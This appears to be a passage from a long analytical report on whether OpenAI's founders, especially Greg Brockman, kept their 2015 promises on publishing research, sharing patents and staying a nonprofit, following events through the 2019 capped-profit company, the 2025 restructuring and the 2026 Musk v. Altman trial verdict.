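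Brockman's example of holding back one dangerous thing is narrower than the position of Sutskever, who was content to keep the science private in general once AI was close. The word "immediately" also suggests that Brockman meant a delay. But the principle he stated before the example is much broader, because a lab that does whatever it judges best for the world can stop publishing for any reason it finds convincing.

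The promise about benefits is the most generous part of Brockman's answer. It is also the hardest to check, because people can see whether a lab has published a paper but can't easily tell whether it has given away all the benefits of that paper. Brockman didn't say whether a paid product would count as giving them away. Taken literally, his promise leaves nothing for investors, so it is a stronger promise about money than anything in the announcement.

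The other question was whether OpenAI believed that humanity's best protection against a malicious AI was to get the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman called extending individual wills the most promising path and repeated the argument about agents of similar ability. He then expressed a doubt that Altman had not shown in December: "But I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He said OpenAI was building an organisation that could look for the answers and act on them, whatever they turned out to be.

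Musk replied six hours later, "Sounds good". That reply and his "Yup" in January make it hard to argue that he expected OpenAI to publish everything forever. They don't weaken his complaint about profit, because the answer he approved promised the benefits to the world.

Brockman wrote these answers for a journalist, so he evidently wasn't trying to hide the reservation. He kept to it in 2019, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 and he told VentureBeat that the lab wanted to develop a norm for "how you can not share". But an answer to a fact checker may never reach readers, so the Reddit session is better evidence of what the public could have known.

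### The rest of 2016

Brockman's other public remarks that year were less revealing. In *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI*, an interview published on 18 April, High (2016) asked which advances were most likely to benefit humanity. Brockman talked about deep learning, self-driving cars and household robots. His model for the lab was Xerox PARC, the research centre that developed the mouse and the graphical interface.

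He made the same comparison in Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*. The article is undated but probably from later in 2016, since it refers to "this past January" as the time when OpenAI began to become a reality. In it, Brockman said that the benefits of AI should be "distributed broadly and evenly". The December 2015 announcement had used nearly the same words about AI itself.

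In a response he wrote for the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd on 27 April, Musk still said that the founders had created OpenAI because AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

On 30 November Brockman testified before a Senate subcommittee at what Route Fifty (2016) described as the first congressional hearing on AI. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he urged the country to compete on applications but cooperate on "open, basic research".

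He told the senators that industry labs were publishing everything they discovered, which let them pool their resources and attract top scientists. The recruiting argument was now public too, though he applied it to the whole industry. Companies kept product details to themselves. DeepMind, for example, had published the methods it used to play Atari games, but not its work applying them to Google's data centres. He argued that a company lost little by sharing the basic method, because the inventor was usually the first to put it to use.

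This is a more modest kind of openness than Altman had offered in 2015, and a for-profit company could easily practise it. Brockman also told the senators that openness had concentrated AI research around the United States, and that the country had to lead in AI. A year earlier he had told Musk that he wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any particular group. He may have emphasised the country because he was addressing senators.

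The testimony recommended planning for safety early, but it didn't repeat the warning that OpenAI might one day stop sharing some of its work.

### Was the public misled?

Altman's record is the most troubling. On 24 June 2015, he wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". On 20 November, he proposed the bylaw requiring the board's consent to release dangerous technology.

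The bylaw would have been a fairly mild restriction. Only technology considered dangerous would have needed the board's approval for release, and the three founders on the planned board could have outvoted its two outsiders. The matching line in employment contracts would have stopped a researcher from releasing dangerous work alone. But Altman didn't say who would decide that a technology was dangerous enough to go to the board. In his reply that day, Musk objected to the corporate structure and didn't mention the clause.

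Three weeks later, Levy asked Altman whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Levy had asked about the kind of AI the bylaw was for, so Altman can't have been thinking only of harmless early software. Perhaps he was speaking loosely, or had changed his mind since November. Either way, he told people something that his own plans contradicted, and Fortune gave its readers the same impression.

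Alexander ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed one four weeks earlier, and mentioning it would have answered part of the criticism, so the secrecy didn't even help OpenAI.

The charge of misleading the public is much weaker against Brockman, and it mostly fails. The announcement he signed only encouraged researchers to publish, and when a Reddit user and a fact checker asked him directly, he told both of them about the reservation. OpenAI was advertising for staff when he answered on Reddit, so people who might have joined for its openness had a fair chance to read his answer.

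He corrected the simpler version only for people who asked, though it was already in the press. Sutskever had told the other founders on 2 January that he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal, but neither man told the public this.

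## What became of the promises about research, patents and money?

For about two years OpenAI operated much as it had announced. It published papers, gave away software and had no investors. It later moved away from the announcement on research, patents and money, while Brockman was its chief technology officer and then its chairman and president.

### Research

OpenAI made its strictest promise about publishing after the launch, on a mission page probably written in the second half of 2017. It said it shared papers at top conferences, free software tools and blog posts, and promised, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the long term, it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private, but only over safety concerns. The page is undated, so the date is an estimate based on its staff count of 60, compared with the 55 people Sutskever had counted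 in July 2017.

The 2015 announcement had left OpenAI free to keep a result private for any reason. The mission page ruled out commercial reasons, so it is a better standard for judging what OpenAI did next.

By January 2018 Brockman was already playing down papers. On the 31st, Musk told him that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Brockman replied that night with a long defence of the lab's record, in which he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". A little over two years earlier, he had signed a post promising to strongly encourage it. OpenAI published his reply in 2024.

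His position is somewhat easier to defend in context. He was answering a chart about papers at ICLR, a major conference, and the announcement had also counted blog posts and code as publishing. In the same email, he wrote that he wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example". But it's hard to lead by example on openness without encouraging papers, which are how researchers normally share results.

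OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 also dropped a line about openly sharing plans and capabilities with a larger community, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a machine-written digest of Simon Willison's comparison of the filings.

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Brockman told Tech Brew in December 2020 (*On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*) that this was the "canonical moment" when the lab accepted that making all its work public wasn't necessarily good. He argued that developers couldn't just hand over a powerful system and leave the world to decide how to use it, because "there's no undo button for open source".

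He was right that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, but that is true of every release, even harmless ones, so it doesn't help much in deciding which models to hold back. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 after holding it back for about nine months, which fits the delay Brockman had described to Wired's fact checker in 2016.

By contrast, OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, private and sold access to it over the internet. In the same interview, Brockman praised GPT-3 as the lab's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable". Keeping the model private made misuse easier to stop and also gave OpenAI something to sell. An outsider can't tell which reason counted for more, but the 2017 page had allowed only the first.

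OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, and gave competition as well as safety as the reason. This fairly plainly broke the 2017 promise.

OpenAI still gives some things away. In August 2025 it released the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download, use and modify them, but OpenAI kept the training data, and its flagship models remain closed. Its researchers still publish papers, so OpenAI has kept its 2015 promise on publishing as written, mainly because the wording was so weak.

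### Patents

The announcement referred to OpenAI's patents "if any". OpenAI now has some, though how many is much less clear. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on an intellectual property law blog, counted eleven patents and applications published that year. It also noted that OpenAI was asking for its patents to be granted much faster than usual. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so OpenAI was still thought to avoid patents for some time after it had started applying for them.

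This evidence is thin, since the count is more than two years old and mixes granted patents with applications. But the hurry is informative, because a lab that only wanted to stop others from patenting its ideas could have published them.

In October 2024 OpenAI publicly pledged how it would use its patents. *Our approach to patents* (2025), the current version of the page, limits OpenAI to using them "defensively". The pledge covers only parties who don't threaten or sue OpenAI, help others do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

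OpenAI's patent pledge offers much less than sharing would. A free licence would give a startup the right to use a method OpenAI has patented. Under the pledge, the startup has only OpenAI's promise not to sue, and it may lose that if OpenAI decides it has done harm. The pledge doesn't define harm, so OpenAI might count taking its customers as harm.

Lawyers noticed the exceptions in OpenAI's patent pledge at once. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), from the patent firm MBHB, said they were so broad that little of the promise remained. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024), attorneys suggested that OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that hold patents in order to sue. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses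 OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, wasn't sure the pledge had any legal backing. He added that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

Courts have offered little guidance on patent pledges. According to the paper *OpenAI's patent pledge*, the first judicial analysis of one came in a British dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech.

OpenAI has come closest to the original promise with its two open models. Their Apache 2.0 licence grants free use of any OpenAI patents that the models themselves would infringe. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 gave it greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property.

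None of this amounts to sharing patents with the world, which Brockman and Sutskever promised in 2015 without any condition about good behaviour. OpenAI might reply that a patent it never enforces does no harm, and that may turn out to be true.

### The billion dollars

The nonprofit received far less than the $1 billion that the announcement had called "committed". In a reply to Musk's first lawsuit, Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, whom they didn't list individually with amounts. At trial, Musk's share was given as $38 million. Donations therefore came to roughly $130 million, or about 13% of the commitment.

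Brockman gave no money himself, though he had signed an announcement that named him among the donors. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed him on the $100,000 he had pledged in 2015. "I did not end up donating, that's true," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026).

Brockman's pledge was trivial in size, a ten-thousandth of the announced billion. But he had mentioned it to persuade others to give, and he alone decided whether to pay it. Musk's unpaid share was thousands of times larger, so he had little standing to complain about the total.

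It is unclear whether the full billion dollars would have kept OpenAI a charity. Brockman testified that computing cost OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and now costs $50 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). A billion dollars would have covered 33 years of computing at the 2017 rate, but would cover only about a week at the present rate.

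OpenAI's spending was never going to stay at its 2017 rate. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI would need to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, and he guessed that AGI might take just under $10 billion in hardware. The $1 billion pledge, if paid in full, would have funded the nonprofit for a few more years, perhaps enough to look harder for other donors, but it wouldn't have covered the cost of ChatGPT.

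### OpenAI LP

Brockman had reached this conclusion by 21 July 2017, when he sent Musk a three-step plan: a research nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, for which he wrote "when: ??". At that point he expected the nonprofit to last about two years in all.

Talks over the for-profit collapsed in September because Musk wanted control. In a joint letter to Musk and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a payoff in two or three years had influenced them, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk on control. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows how quickly the prospect of equity could distort their judgement, even though their lab had advertised its freedom from financial obligations.

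By January 2018 Brockman again favored trying to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In the email in which he played down papers, he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and advised, "Try our best to remain a non-profit". He also reported that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The founders had considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, until Musk refused to support it.

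On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors. The post, OpenAI (2019), has the same two named authors as the launch announcement, Brockman and Sutskever, so the two texts make a fair comparison.

| Subject | December 2015 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | "only a tiny fraction" of $1 billion in the next few years | "billions of dollars in upcoming years" |
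| Structure | "the goal and the structure are right" | no existing legal structure "strikes the right balance" |
| Return | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | up to 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| Who gains | "everyone rather than shareholders" | investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit |
| Papers and patents | encouragement to publish, patents for the world | nothing |

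Under the cap, someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before any excess from that investment went to the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever justified the high cap by the risk, and expected lower caps in later rounds. They also predicted that a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff, and all of that surplus would belong to the nonprofit.

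They built in protections. The company's main legal duty was to its charter, a statement of principles, and investors had to sign an agreement accepting that this duty might lose them money. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Brockman chaired the nonprofit's board while working for the company.

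The same day, Brockman and Sutskever published a personal essay, *The OpenAI Mission*, on Brockman's blog. They gave the new structure one sentence, explaining that it would help raise capital to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits. The rest is about why AGI matters. They imagined computerised doctors who pool vast clinical experience and treat everyone cheaply, and they worried about malicious users and badly specified goals.

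The essay is a weak defence of OpenAI LP because hardly anyone objected to the goal. The question was whether investors would change how OpenAI pursued it. The authors nearly addressed this when they compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company" and warned that unchecked companies clear rainforests and get children smoking, but they didn't apply the warning to the company they had just announced.

In the LP announcement, OpenAI said it planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Four months later Microsoft invested, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit. By the summer of 2020, however, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3.

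### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The new company has ordinary shares, with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would betray the charitable purpose, which it quoted as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The purpose in the 2015 certificate was different and included seeking to open-source technology, so the directors must have amended the certificate before the letter was written.

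Molo, an opponent of OpenAI, said at the trial that the foundation owns "about a quarter" of the company, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). A quarter of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be $213 billion, but Brockman valued the foundation's equity at over $150 billion. He may have used an older valuation, or new investors may have diluted the foundation's share.

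Under the 2019 terms, the foundation was due everything above the caps, which could have been nearly all of a vast fortune or nothing. It exchanged that claim for a definite share of the company's value, and about three quarters of the gains now go to others. The exchange leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI is modestly successful, but far worse off if the company achieves the success Brockman and Sutskever described in 2019.

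The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was still in the nonprofit's tax forms for 2022 and 2023, as Bizz Buzz reported, years after OpenAI had taken on investors. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in the form for 2024, OpenAI cut the mission to a single sentence that omitted the phrase.

### Brockman's testimony

Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May 2026. Questioned by Molo, he acknowledged that he held a stake worth almost $30 billion and had invested no money. Molo asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called such questions "theatrical grandstanding".

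In response to the wider charge, Brockman said the mission had never changed. Asked about OpenAI's charter, he testified, "I think it is still accurate". He also argued that the company had created "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history".

That claim has some merit. Donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million, and its stake is now worth more than a thousand times as much. Molo instead compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The comparison is unfair about the money, since the foundation became far richer. It fits the research better, because the public was supposed to get that for free.

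Brockman's stake is harder to defend with his own words. In 2016 he was prepared to tell Wired that OpenAI would give all the benefits away. By his figures, his personal holding is now about a fifth the size of the foundation's. His testimony about the mission doesn't address who receives the benefits, which can change even if the mission stays the same.

He also testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The surviving record mostly supports him. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for Musk and has four children with him, conceded that she knew of no such commitment. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", which suggests he didn't think he had one. Four months later, when Brockman wrote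 "try our best" in an email to a donor who was about to leave, he was expressing an intention rather than making a commitment.

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk and "pretty morally bankrupt". He described the journal as painful, personal writing and said he wasn't ashamed of any of it. The entry shows that he thought he owed Musk something, but it concerns cutting Musk out and isn't evidence that Brockman had promised anyone that OpenAI would do without a for-profit.

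His denial also covers only what he did or didn't tell Musk. OpenAI publicly announced itself as a nonprofit, and people who joined or donated had their own reasons to expect it to stay one.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk had claimed breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He had dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

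The law allowed three years to sue on the first claim and two on the second, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI pointed to the creation of OpenAI LP in 2019, before both dates.

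OpenAI had the stronger case on this point. It had sent Musk the LP announcement before publication, and he asked only that it say explicitly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit. Documents from Zilis's cross-examination also showed that Musk had considered investing in it, declined, and called himself "supportive in spirit".

The court did not decide whether Brockman or anyone else had broken a promise. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. Savitt called the finding "substantive" when he spoke to reporters, and Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quoted him as saying it exposed a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jurors did not find that. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they also did not reach OpenAI's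 defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. The appeal would probably be decided on when Musk knew about the for-profit. Even if he won, another court would still have to decide what OpenAI's founders had owed the charity.
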